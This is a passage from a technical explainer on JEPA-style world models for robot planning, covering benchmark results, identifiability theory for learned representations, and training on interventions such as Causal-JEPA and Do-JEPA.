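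In tests, V-JEPA 2-AC controlled Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In three tests of reaching for a point, it brought the gripper within 4 centimetres of the goal. The baselines were Octo, which imitates recorded actions, and Cosmos, which generates video and had been trained on 20 million hours of it. All three systems were good at reaching, but they differed more clearly at handling objects, where V-JEPA 2-AC did best overall. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with 4 minutes for Cosmos, so predicting representations also required much less computation. But V-JEPA 2-AC did not work out the stages of a task. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it received three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. It followed them in order for a fixed 4, 10 and 4 steps.

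LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. Its encoder and predictor train together on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. On Push-T it succeeded in 96 per cent of test episodes, compared with 92 per cent for DINO-WM and 78 per cent for PLDM, another JEPA trained from scratch. The lead over DINO-WM is only two of the 50 episodes. LeWorldModel has a clearer advantage in speed, planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube, and worse than both rivals at Two-Room, the simplest task, in which an agent must find its way through a door.

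The cube results call for some caution because Fu and colleagues found that a motionless robot passed the original test, which checked only the cube's position, in 42.7 per cent of episodes. When they also required the gripper to be in the right place, the rate fell to 2.7 per cent.

Their own system, LeWAM, released in October 2026, has about 17 million parameters and learns a policy together with the world model. The policy proposes action sequences, and the planner uses the predictor to adjust them and choose the best. On simulated tasks with a lot of contact with objects, LeWAM's average success rate was 89.7 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for LeWorldModel. On one of these tasks, hanging up a tool, LeWorldModel succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time, not far above the 26 per cent for random actions.

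Little of the improvement seems to come from a better world model. On four tasks where Fu and colleagues measured both, the policy alone succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, and planning with the world model raised this to 91.5 per cent. They also removed the policy and planned with the predictor alone, as LeWorldModel does. LeWAM then did better than LeWorldModel on the cube task (86.0 against 63.8 per cent) but worse on Push-T (84.0 against 92.4 per cent). LeWAM's main advantage is that it starts its search from actions like those in its training data.

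On a physical robot, Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM's policy without planning. In 90 trials across three tasks, it succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.9 per cent for Diffusion Policy, an imitation method without a world model, and 28.9 per cent for π0.5, a large model that also takes instructions in words. LeWAM is therefore competitive as an imitator, but all its planning results come from simulators.

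### Why distant goals are harder

In most of the simulated tests, the goal was an image from only 25 time steps ahead. Fu and colleagues tested more distant goals on four tasks. LeWorldModel's success rate on the cube task fell from 100 per cent at 25 steps to zero at 50. At 100 steps, its average over the four tasks was 10.9 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for LeWAM. More than half of LeWAM's lead came from the cube task, where it succeeded 82 per cent of the time. On a puzzle that requires pressing buttons in the right order, it succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time.

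The programmer Benjamin Bai ran into the same problem in *LeMario* (2026), when he rebuilt LeWorldModel for the video game Super Mario Bros. He trained the model on 737,134 frames from 280 episodes. Neighbouring frames look so similar that predicting no change is hard to beat, but the model outperformed strong baselines at predicting five steps ahead, and it used the button presses. Planning brought Mario within two and five pixels of nearby goals. However, accurate short-term prediction was not enough to make progress through the level. With a distant goal image, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle.

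One reason is that small prediction errors build up over a long sequence. Another is the way the planner measures distance. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* points out that distance between representations is a by-product of training and need not measure progress towards a goal. Suppose a wall stands between the arm and the goal in the robot arm example, and the only way round starts with two moves left to (−4, 0). The squared distance to the goal would rise from 13 to 53, so a planner that looks two moves ahead would reject this plan even if it predicted every move perfectly. The paper proposes using the order of steps in recorded episodes to learn how long it takes to get from one state to another, and planning with that measure instead.

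A planner can also fail because it scores plans at the wrong point. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that carry out only the first part of a plan before planning again, but score the whole plan by its predicted final state. Scoring the predicted state at the end of the part carried out repaired performance on Push-T and Two-Room. A low success rate therefore does not always mean that the world model is poor. Probe results support this, since probes recovered the agent's position in Two-Room about as well from LeWorldModel as from PLDM, which planned better there.

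### What people supply

These world models do not need rewards or labels that mark causes and effects, but they still depend on *human-supplied context*, which is causal information that people provide and the system does not discover.

| System | Recordings | Who or what chose the actions | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of internet video, then 62 hours of robot video | People steering the robot | Photographs, three for each pick-and-place task |
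| LeWorldModel | 10,000 to 20,000 episodes for each simulated task | Scripts, a trained policy and expert demonstrations | A later frame of a recorded episode |
| LeWAM (simulated tasks) | About 236 hours across ten tasks | Scripts, random actions and demonstrations | A later frame of a recorded episode |
| LeMario | 737,134 game frames | Recorded button presses | Images from the game |

The recordings contain a lot of human knowledge even though they are unlabeled. V-JEPA 2's videos include a large collection of tutorials, in which people demonstrate actions that work. Its developers also filtered their largest source of video to keep videos similar to those in existing collections of human activities. In the simulated tasks, programmers wrote the physics, and many of the recordings come from scripts that already solve the task. The action records also show which changes the agent caused,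 which video alone does not. Maes and colleagues suggest inferring the actions from the observed changes, which would reduce the need for such records.

People also supply the goal images, which specify very little. A photograph of a cup on a shelf shows where the cup should end up, but not which ways of getting it there are acceptable. If the robot arm knocks over a vase outside the camera's view, the distance to the goal image doesn't change. LeCun's full design has a separate cost module for scoring predicted states, but V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and LeWAM plan using the distance to the goal image. The only additions are limits on the size of each action and, in LeWAM, a small penalty for departing from the policy's proposals.

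## When a learned representation matches the real causes

Maes and colleagues could read a cube's position from LeWorldModel's representation almost perfectly, but their probe may have combined dozens of numbers, so the position may not correspond to any single number in the representation. Whether training can produce a representation in which each number stands for one real cause is a question of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it under stated assumptions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) expresses this as a test on pairs of models. The quantity is identifiable if any two models that fit the same evidence must also match on that quantity.

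Two models can represent the same causes in harmlessly different ways. One may list a cup's position first and the other third, or one may use centimetres and the other inches. Theorists usually ignore such differences when they say that a model has recovered each cause separately. Recovery *up to a rotation* is a weaker result, in which the representation contains all the causes but may mix them together.

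### Two causes mixed by a rotation

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let c be the cup's position and k the knife's, each measured from its average and in units of its usual spread. One encoder might output c and k. Another might output

u = (c + k)/√2 and v = (k − c)/√2

which describes the same two positions on axes turned by 45 degrees. The second encoder loses no information, because c = (u − v)/√2 and k = (u + v)/√2. But if a controller raises u by 1 and leaves v alone, the cup and the knife both move by 0.71. To move only the cup by 1, it would have to raise u by 0.71 and lower v by 0.71, and it can't know this without knowing how the encoder mixed the two positions.

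Both encoders have the same prediction loss, because rotations preserve distances. Suppose a predictor is wrong by 0.3 about the cup and by −0.4 about the knife, a squared error of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. In the mixed coordinates, the same mistake is −0.07 in u and −0.49 in v, which also gives a squared error of 0.25. The SIGReg penalty cannot distinguish the encoders either, because its target, an isotropic Gaussian, is unchanged by rotation. Zheng and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, no criterion based only on the distribution of the representation can distinguish them.

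Prediction alone narrows down the representation even less. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that if a JEPA predicts with zero error, one can stretch, skew or rotate its representation by any invertible linear map, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. They also trained JEPAs separately on different views of the same scenes and found that an approximately linear map translated one model's representation into the other's, so the models had learned much the same information in different coordinates.

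### What LeJEPA training recovers

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) that, under certain assumptions, the learned representation differs from the real hidden variables only by a rotation. They consider worlds in which an unknown process turns N hidden variables into images or other observations. These worlds have three properties.

1. The hidden variables are independent of one another, and so are their changes.
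2. Their distribution stays the same over time.
3. The next value of each variable is a function of its present value plus independent noise.

In the main case each variable follows a bell curve and drifts according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. Training makes the representations of successive observations as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. The theorem states that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when the representation equals Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

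Training removes curvature because curved functions are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a coordinate that is a linear function of the hidden variables has a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next. A purely quadratic coordinate has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any curvature therefore raises the loss, but rotating the axes does not.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that within this class of worlds only Gaussian variables allow such a guarantee. The encoder learns the most predictable functions of the hidden variables. The most predictable function of a variable is a straight line only if the slope of the logarithm of the variable's probability density is also a straight line, and only Gaussian distributions have this property. With other distributions, the most predictable function still always increases with the variable, but it is curved.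 Gaussian variables are necessary but not sufficient, since some worlds with Gaussian variables do not follow the drift equation above.

Small departures from the ideal do limited damage, as long as the world itself is Gaussian. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the representation's covariance differs from the target by ε, the expected squared error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

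With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.12, summed over all the variables.

The hidden variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose one variable has a correlation of 0.99 between successive moments and another has 0.95. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of about 0.98, so it is more predictable than the fast variable. An encoder with two coordinates will then record the slow variable and its square, and lose the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in their experiments, and they calculate that avoiding it requires the fastest variable to change at most twice as fast as the slowest. A robot's surroundings hardly ever meet this condition, so its encoder could lose fast changes that the robot needs to track, such as a glass falling.

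In simulations that met the assumptions, the learned representation recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables nearly perfectly. A second experiment used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian drift, a linear function of the true angles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the representation. When a trained policy moved the arm, a linear function never explained more than about half. The arm and camera were the same both times, but the policy favoured certain poses and moved the two joints at different speeds. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk, but most robot recordings, including those used to train V-JEPA 2-AC, come from people or scripts pursuing a goal.

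The theorem is also limited as a result about causality, because it assumes that no hidden variable affects any other and that nobody acts. It recovers the causes of the image, but a causal graph of those causes would have no arrows between them.

### Planning with a rotated representation

An unknown rotation does no harm to some kinds of planning. Klindt and colleagues prove that an agent with the representation Qz finds the same best plan as one that sees the true variables, provided that the cost of a state z under action a satisfies

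ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every rotation or reflection R

and the cost of the final state does too. The distance to a goal meets the condition if the goal rotates along with the state. This happens automatically when the same encoder processes the goal image, as in LeWorldModel. In a test with 30 pairs of start and goal positions for Reacher, plans made with the encoder trained on Gaussian drift were statistically indistinguishable from plans made with the true joint angles.

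A cost that depends on only one variable does not meet the condition. If the cost is k², which penalizes moving the knife from its usual place, a state with c = 0 and k = 1 has cost 1, but a quarter turn changes it into a state with k = 0, which has cost 0. A cost that no rotation changes can depend only on the state's distance from the origin, so it cannot single out the knife or any other variable.

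Klindt and colleagues nevertheless list quadratic costs written in the learned coordinates among their applications, though they note that such a cost "silently corresponds" to a different one in the true variables. The difference can be dangerous. Suppose an engineer mistakes v for the knife's position and penalises v² to keep the knife still. Starting from c = k = 0, sliding the cup alone by 1 gives a penalty of 0.5, while sliding both by 1 gives none, so a planner that solves this problem perfectly drags the knife along with the cup.

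An engineer can repair this if they know which variable to look for. Since k is a weighted sum of u and v, a linear probe trained on images labelled with the knife's position will recover the weights, and the engineer can write the cost in terms of the probe's output. Ideally, this takes only about as many labelled images as there are coordinates. But somebody has to supply labels for each variable that matters, including any that a guardrail objective is meant to protect.

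### Using actions to separate the causes

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies worlds in which hidden variables can affect one another and the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. Under further conditions, training recovers the state and the average effect of each action, though again only up to a rotation.

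One condition is that actions vary even when the state does not. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.25a, where z is the current state, z′ is the next state and a is the action, and a driver always chooses a = 2z. Every recording fits the rule z′ = z equally well, and a model that learns this rule will wrongly predict that actions have no effect. If the driver deviates only slightly from the habit, the training error can be tiny while predictions about unusual actions are far off. Zhang and colleagues prove that this amplification of error can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the direction where actions vary least.

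Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use actions to remove the rotation itself. In their model, each hidden cause s_i follows its own structural equation,

s_i(t) = f_i(parents of s_i at t − 1, a(t − 1), ε_i(t))

where the disturbances ε_i are independent of one another. Actions may alter every one of these mechanisms. If they alter them in enough different ways, training recovers each cause separately, apart from its place in the list and a possible stretching of its scale.

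The cup and the knife show why this works. Suppose the noise in each position has variance 1, and an action such as shaking the cup's tray raises the cup's noise variance to 4. The noises in c and k are still independent, but the noises in the mixed coordinates u and v now have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The predictor must treat the noise in each coordinate as independent, so it fits the unmixed encoder better. If the variances were equal, the covariance would be zero and the two encoders would be indistinguishable.

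For d causes, the theorem requires 2d + 1 suitable actions. In the Gaussian version, an action can shift each cause's mean and change its spread, which gives 2d quantities. One action serves as a baseline, and the other 2d must change these quantities in independent ways relative to it. With two causes, the cup and the knife, this would take five actions, and with five causes it would take eleven.

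### How well action-modulated JEPA works

Liu and colleagues built a system on this principle called *action-modulated JEPA* (A-JEPA). Its predictor outputs an expected value and a spread for each coordinate, both of which depend on the action. To evaluate the system, they paired each true cause with a different learned coordinate and averaged the strength of the rank correlations. This match score is 1 if each cause has a coordinate of its own.

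In simulations with five causes, the match score was 0.857 with five different actions and 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires at least eleven, so the system can get fairly close without the guarantee. The score depended much more on whether the system could observe everything. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the observation, so that different states began to look alike, the score fell from 0.958 to 0.531.

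Finding the arrows between causes was harder than finding the causes. Even with match scores around 0.96, the best F1 score for the arrows was about 0.70. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported. Most of the arrows the method reported were real, but it missed many others. An overseer relying on the model would miss the side effects that those arrows represent. The method also assumes that the graph has no loops between different causes, which excludes cases such as a heater and a room's temperature affecting each other through a thermostat.

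Results on OGB, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, show most clearly that a representation can contain information about the true causes without separating them. A decoder trained on the representation of PLDM, one of the rival JEPAs, explained 98.9 per cent of the variation in the true state, but PLDM's match score was 0.485. A-JEPA's match score was 0.865 in a preliminary run. A-JEPA had a higher match score than PLDM and LeWorldModel in all four visual environments, though its preliminary score on Push-T was 0.620. Two of the seven factors on Push-T describe how far the pusher is about to move, which a single image does not show.

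These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues chose the size of the representation partly by comparing how well different sizes matched the true states, which are known only in a simulator. On OGB they used 14 coordinates for 7 factors, so half the coordinates could be mixtures of factors without lowering the score. The competing methods had the same number of coordinates, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute scores.

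Liu and colleagues also changed single coordinates of a model trained on Reacher. Changing the coordinate matched to the inner joint altered both parts of the arm, while changing the one matched to the outer joint mainly altered the outer part. They interpret this as a causal link from the inner joint to the outer one. It could also mean that the inner-joint coordinate still mixes the two joints, since its match score was only about 0.80.

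In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on recordings of three kinds of robot and tested, without further training, on two others, Franka and Sawyer. The table gives the accuracy (R²) of predictions 1 and 20 steps ahead. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average.

| Unseen robot | Steps ahead | A-JEPA | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
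| Franka | 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Franka | 20 | 0.91 | 0.01 | −8.73 |
| Sawyer | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Sawyer | 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 | −13.32 |

A-JEPA's predictions are clearly more stable, but the test compares them with the model's own encoding of the later images, not with the robots' true positions. An encoder that discarded whatever is hard to predict would also score well. The result is therefore good evidence that the learned dynamics transfer, but only weak evidence that A-JEPA's representation matches the real causes.

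### Separating causes without actions

DSReg, a method from Zheng and colleagues, needs neither actions nor labels. It starts from a representation that is correct up to a rotation and searches for the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies between observations and coordinates. Suppose one sensor responds only to the cup and another only to the knife. The coordinates c and k then give two dependencies, one per sensor, while u and v give four because each sensor depends on both coordinates. DSReg therefore favors c and k. Engineers can apply it to a model they have already trained.

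The proof requires that no two causes affect exactly the same set of observed variables, though the sets may overlap or one may contain the other. This condition is mild for sensors fixed to different parts of a machine but demanding for a camera. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, each can affect any pixel, so raw pixels alone would not separate them. DSReg also depends on the assumptions behind the representation it starts from, such as the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues.

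### How realistic the assumptions are

All these results assume that observations reveal the full hidden state. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) proves that if two different states produce the same image, no model can recover the difference from that image. Its examples of properties that can be hidden this way are mass, charge and internal temperature. A sequence of images can reveal more, since a heavy box moves differently from a light one when pushed, but the encoder then has to process the whole sequence. Much of what people care about in a scene is similarly hidden, such as whether a bottle contains water or acid. For alignment, full observability is the most damaging of the assumptions, and A-JEPA's match score fell sharply when it did not hold.

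The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful, because one disturbance often affects several things. Suppose a gust of wind pushes both the cup and the knife, so that their noises each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The noises in u and v are then uncorrelated. A learner that assumes independent noise will select the mixed coordinates over the true ones, and more data of the same kind will only increase its confidence in them. Liu and colleagues found that A-JEPA tolerated most of the other noise shapes they tested, but they kept the noises independent in those tests.

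The theorems also assume that the representation has exactly as many coordinates as there are causes. Klindt and colleagues tried other sizes in a simulated world with eight hidden variables. An encoder with too few coordinates recovered about one variable per coordinate well and mostly lost the others, and it is still unclear what determines which ones it keeps. They could also estimate the right number without labels. As they added coordinates, the representation spread evenly over all of them up to the true number, but not beyond it. This worked in both settings they tried, but a real scene, such as a kitchen or a street, may have no definite number of causes.

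Nobody can confirm most of these assumptions from recordings. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone can't show whether the hidden variables are Gaussian, and Liu and colleagues say their conditions are hard to verify in real settings. An engineer can still test a trained model by moving the cup, leaving everything else in place, and counting how many of the model's coordinates change. Pairs of observations from before and after such an intervention can also serve as training data.

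## Training on interventions instead of observations

A world model trained only on recordings can credit an outcome to the wrong cause, as in the earlier example where gentle grips appeared to break cups. Several papers change the training task to prevent such mistakes. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) hides objects from the predictor, *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) reruns a simulator with a different action, and *CI-JEPA* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) edits photographs. All three use the vocabulary of interventions or counterfactuals, but only *Do-JEPA* changes what happens in the environment.

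### Hiding an object and removing it

Suppose a red ball rolls into a blue ball and sets it moving. If an engineer blanks out the red ball in the recording, the predictor receives less information, but the collision still took place and the blue ball still moves. The predictor can use that motion to work out where the red ball must have been. If the engineer instead takes the red ball off the table and starts again, there is no collision and the blue ball stays where it is. *PhysMind* (2026) makes the same distinction between hiding an object and removing it for a set of test questions in which an object disappears. The altered scene must be simulated again, because removing one object can also change later collisions between others.

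Blanking out the gripper or the cup does not correct confounding, because gentle grips and broken cups remain correlated. To find out how the grip affects the cup, one would have to grip the same cup twice from the same starting state, once gently and once firmly.

### Masking an object's history

Causal-JEPA, released in February 2026, uses an encoder that divides each video frame into *slots*. A slot is a list of 128 numbers that ideally describes one object. The encoder learns to form slots without labels, by making the slots compete for different parts of the frame. Its weights then stay fixed while the predictor trains.

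1. Take a short history, such as six frames, and pick some objects at random.
2. Keep each chosen object's slot in the earliest frame and replace its later slots with placeholders. The earliest slot shows which object is missing, which the predictor could not otherwise tell because slots have no fixed order.
3. Have the predictor fill in the missing slots and predict every slot in the coming frames.
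4. Add up the squared errors:

loss = Σ_(masked past slots) ‖ẑ − z‖² + Σ_(all future slots) ‖ẑ − z‖²

Without masking, a predictor can do well by continuing each object's own motion and ignoring collisions. When an object's history is masked, the other objects are the main evidence of where it went. Nam and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor must then use the object's *influence neighbourhood*, the smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about it.

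An object's influence neighbourhood may contain its effects as well as its causes, along with variables that merely share a hidden cause with it. The blue ball is in the red ball's neighbourhood because the blue ball's motion is evidence about the red ball, although it did not cause the red ball's approach. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe masking as an intervention on what the predictor can observe, and say that "causal" refers to stable predictive links from past to future "rather than claims of causal identifiability". A survey, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), credits the method with "object-level latent interventions", which readers could wrongly take to mean that somebody intervened on the objects.

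### What the scores for masking measure

The main test uses CLEVRER, a benchmark of 20,000 simulated five-second videos of colliding objects (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019). Its counterfactual questions ask which of up to four events would or would not happen if a given object were removed. A model must judge every option correctly to get a question right, and random guessing succeeds 10.3 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly with two slot encoders.

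| Objects masked in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.68 | 41.10 |
| 1 | 49.67 | 43.13 |
| 2 | 50.25 | 60.19 |
| 3 | 63.60 | 43.77 |
| 4 | 68.81 | 34.06 |

The right number of objects to mask depends on the encoder. Masking four objects raises accuracy by 21 percentage points with VideoSAUR but lowers it by 7 with SAVi.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from masking whole objects. Nam and colleagues also masked individual slots at random, regardless of object. Accuracy was 68.88 per cent when they masked the same share of slots as in the four-object condition, and 69.81 per cent when they masked blocks of slots. So masking a large part of the input helps on CLEVRER, but there is no sign that masking it object by object is better.

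Causal-JEPA also never simulates the removal of an object. It extends each video by 32 frames with all the objects still present. A separate question-answering network, ALOE, then trains on these predicted sequences and on labelled answers, and it learns about the effects of removing objects largely from those labels.

*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ALOE, found that about 47 per cent of the counterfactual questions remove an object that hit nothing. About 45 per cent of the remaining questions have the same answers as a question about what actually happened. So about 71 per cent of the questions can be answered from a description of the original video, although a model still has to recognise which ones they are. ALOE scored 75.6 per cent overall in 2020, but 59.8 per cent on the harder questions.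 Ding and colleagues already trained it partly by masking objects, and without that task it scored 68.7 per cent. They used a different encoder and gave ALOE the recorded videos, so their results are not strictly comparable with those of Causal-JEPA. Still, Causal-JEPA's overall score of 68.81 per cent is weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning, because a model could reach it mostly on the easy questions.

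The results on Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, are better evidence that masking whole objects is useful. Causal-JEPA planned successfully 88.67 per cent of the time, compared with 76.00 per cent for the same model without masking. DINO-WM, which represents each image as 196 patches, reached 91.33 per cent, but Causal-JEPA used 1.02 per cent as many input numbers and planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM. The shape of the mask mattered more on this task. Hiding a quarter of the slots in blocks reduced success to 55.33 per cent, while hiding individual slots still gave 84.67 per cent.

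### Running the same moment twice

A simulator can start from the same state more than once and apply a different action each time. *UWM-JEPA* (May 2026) describes an early version of this approach, in which the simulator runs randomly chosen actions from one state and the predictor learns to match each outcome. Do-JEPA, released in September 2026, trains on the difference between two outcomes.

Resani and Shi save the full state of the simulator, including its random-number generator. They run it once with an action a and once with a *reference action* a∅, which is usually to do nothing. The training target is the difference between the two resulting representations:

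Δz = z^a − z^(a∅)

In the drone example from the first section, the same gust blows in both runs, so the difference between them is the 2 metres caused by the thruster. This depends on restoring the simulator's entire state. In an early version, Resani and Shi restored the objects' positions but not the simulator's record of which objects were touching, and repeated runs no longer matched.

Here is an invented example of what such a pair reveals. A robot pushes a cup, which then bumps into a jug, while a clock runs on the wall. The table shows how far each object has moved after one step and after two.

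| Object | With the push | Without the push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2, then 4 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 4 |
| Jug | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| Clock hand | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 |

Do-JEPA derives several training signals from these differences.

- The *effect loss* concerns what the action changed. The predictor runs once with the push and once without it, and the loss is the squared error of the predicted difference, ‖Δẑ − Δz‖². A model that expects the push to move the clock hand pays for that error even if it predicts the cup perfectly.
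- The *support loss* concerns where the action entered. The model assigns each slot i a weight m_i, and the weights add up to 1. The target y_i is the slot's share of the total squared response in the first step, which is 1 for the cup and 0 for the others. The loss is −Σ y_i log m_i. It is 0.36 if the model gives the cup a weight of 0.7, and 4.6 if it gives the cup 0.01.
- The *propagation loss* concerns how the effect travelled. The jug starts to respond one step after the cup, so the pair labels "cup to jug" as a link. The model has an adjustable gate for every ordered pair of slots, and the loss penalises gates that disagree with the labels.
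- The *invariance loss* concerns what stayed the same. It penalises any predicted effect on the clock hand and any open gate leading to it.

Another term, the context loss, penalises any difference between the predicted effects of the same action in two images that differ only in something irrelevant to the physics, such as a pattern around the border.

The labels describe only what happened in the pair. If a gentler push had left the object short of the jug, the labels would show no link between the two, even though one exists.

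### Finding where an action enters and where its effect goes

Resani and Shi tested the support and propagation losses in an artificial system where they knew the right answers. Four objects form a ring, and each can affect the next. An action strikes one object at an imprecise location, so the model has to infer which one. Three other variables are irrelevant to the action but strongly correlated with it in the training data, and the test data reverses that correlation.

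In this test, a *sparse mask*, which forces the model to send each action to only one place, picked an irrelevant variable every time. This contradicts the common assumption that such a constraint is enough for a model to find the right variable. Adding the effect loss did not help, because later steps in the model could carry the effect from the wrong variable to wherever it was needed. When Resani and Shi also added the support loss and made the mask sharper, the model chose the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases, but they did not test these two changes separately. The high score is less surprising than it seems, since the support loss trains the model on labels that identify the object. The test does show that paired runs can supply these labels without anyone writing down the causal graph.

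Resani and Shi scored the gates using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher value than a randomly chosen pair without one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The propagation loss raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.975, and the average gate values identified exactly the four links of the ring.

The method needs observations frequent enough to separate a cause from its effect. If A affects B and B affects C between two frames, the data look the same as if A had affected both directly. In a second artificial system, the F1 score for direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when each frame covered two steps of the process, and to 0.337 when it covered four, but the prediction error hardly changed. An overseer who checked only prediction error would not notice that the model's account of cause and effect had become wrong.

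### Results from images

To test the effect loss on images, Resani and Shi fine-tuned LeWorldModel, the small JEPA described earlier, on 10,000 pairs from Push-T. They also trained a control model on both runs of every pair as ordinary examples, without comparing them, to separate the benefit of the effect loss from the benefit of extra data. With the effect loss, the error in predicted effects was 28.4 per cent lower than the control's, and ordinary predictions improved as well.

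But that figure measures error in each model's own representation. When Resani and Shi translated the predictions into movements of the block, the error on pairs where the block moved was only 7 per cent lower, and both models were about as inaccurate as a guess that the block would not move. The choice of interventions to train on matters as much as the loss. When the models were trained on the kind of action sequences that experts use, the effect loss reduced the physical error by 13.5 per cent, and both models clearly beat the guess. However, models trained on the artificially balanced pairs did worse with the effect loss than without it when tested on expert sequences.

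In CausalWorld, a simulator in which a robot finger pushes a block, training a model from scratch with the effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20 per cent when the block's mass and friction changed. However, the error in predicting what would actually happen rose by 51 to 53 per cent. Resani and Shi avoided this increase by first training a model normally and then fine-tuning it with the effect loss. Ordinary prediction error then changed by between −4 and +2 per cent, and the error in predicted effects under changed physics still fell by about 13 per cent.

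In a model that received the physical variables directly, the context loss roughly halved the error when a misleading correlation reversed. When the model had to learn its representation from images, the same penalty made predictions worse because it also suppressed differences that carried information about the physics.

Using Causal-JEPA's slots on Push-T, Resani and Shi measured the error in the block's predicted position when a misleading visual pattern reversed. The error was 39.0 pixels with their version of masking, 27.2 with Do-JEPA, and 24.9 with the control, which used the same additional runs as Do-JEPA but as ordinary examples. Do-JEPA was slightly better than the control at predicting whether the block would move, and slightly worse at predicting how far. Most of Do-JEPA's advantage over masking therefore came from the additional examples of what actions do, not from training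 on the difference.

Better predictions of effects have not yet led to better planning. Fine-tuning all of LeWorldModel with the effect loss cut its planning success from 94 to 54 per cent, and the control's fell to 58 per cent. Resani and Shi then froze the model and added a small correction that is zero when the robot does nothing. The planner succeeded in 87.7 per cent of 600 episodes with the correction and 87.8 per cent without it.

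### Editing photographs

CI-JEPA, released in October 2026, alters images instead of events. Dutta and colleagues covered the centres of flowers in photographs, or blurred or tinted the background, and trained a predictor to estimate how each edit would change the encoder's representation. A classifier built on the result identified 78.14 per cent of the validation images correctly, compared with 77.55 per cent for an ordinary JEPA. The difference is six of the 1,020 images, and Dutta and colleagues caution against treating it as statistically significant without repeated runs.

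Dutta and colleagues also measured how far each edit moved the representation. Covering the centre moved it by 4.42 on average, tinting the background by 3.48 and blurring it by 2.83. They hoped for this order, but they did not measure these distances for the ordinary JEPA, so the order may have nothing to do with their training method. The edits also differ in size and strength. They say that their results do not establish causal feature discovery. The experiment tests what an encoder responds to, which helps show whether a classifier relies on backgrounds, but it provides no evidence about what an action would do to a flower.

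### Replacing the simulator

Resani and Shi note that two trials on a real robot never have the same exact starting state or the same disturbances, so the difference between them is noisy and may be biased.

One substitute is ordinary recordings of actions. *WhatIf* sets out when these are as good as interventions for predicting the next state:

p(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | h, do(a))

where h is the recorded history. The equation holds if h contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and if every action of interest sometimes occurs after that history. Hidden physical properties do no harm as long as they did not influence the choice. The fragile cups violate the condition, because the person steering the robot knew more than the camera recorded. Engineers could record that knowledge too, or let the robot choose its grip at random.

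Randomized trials measure only average effects, and they need more data than comparing actions in the same situation. *WhatIf* shows that this paired comparison multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If ρ is 0.9, separate trials need ten times as many runs for the same precision. Even *WhatIf* relies on paired runs in a simulator to check its counterfactual predictions.

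Another substitute is a learned world model. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a robot's recorded attempt, returns to a decision point inside a video-predicting world model, and tries other actions from there. The robot's policy learns from comparing the branches, and new physical trials keep correcting the world model. On three tasks with real robots, success rates were 11 to 12 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method. Within eight hours of training on one robot, the policy beat the average human player at tossing balls and at tabletop curling.

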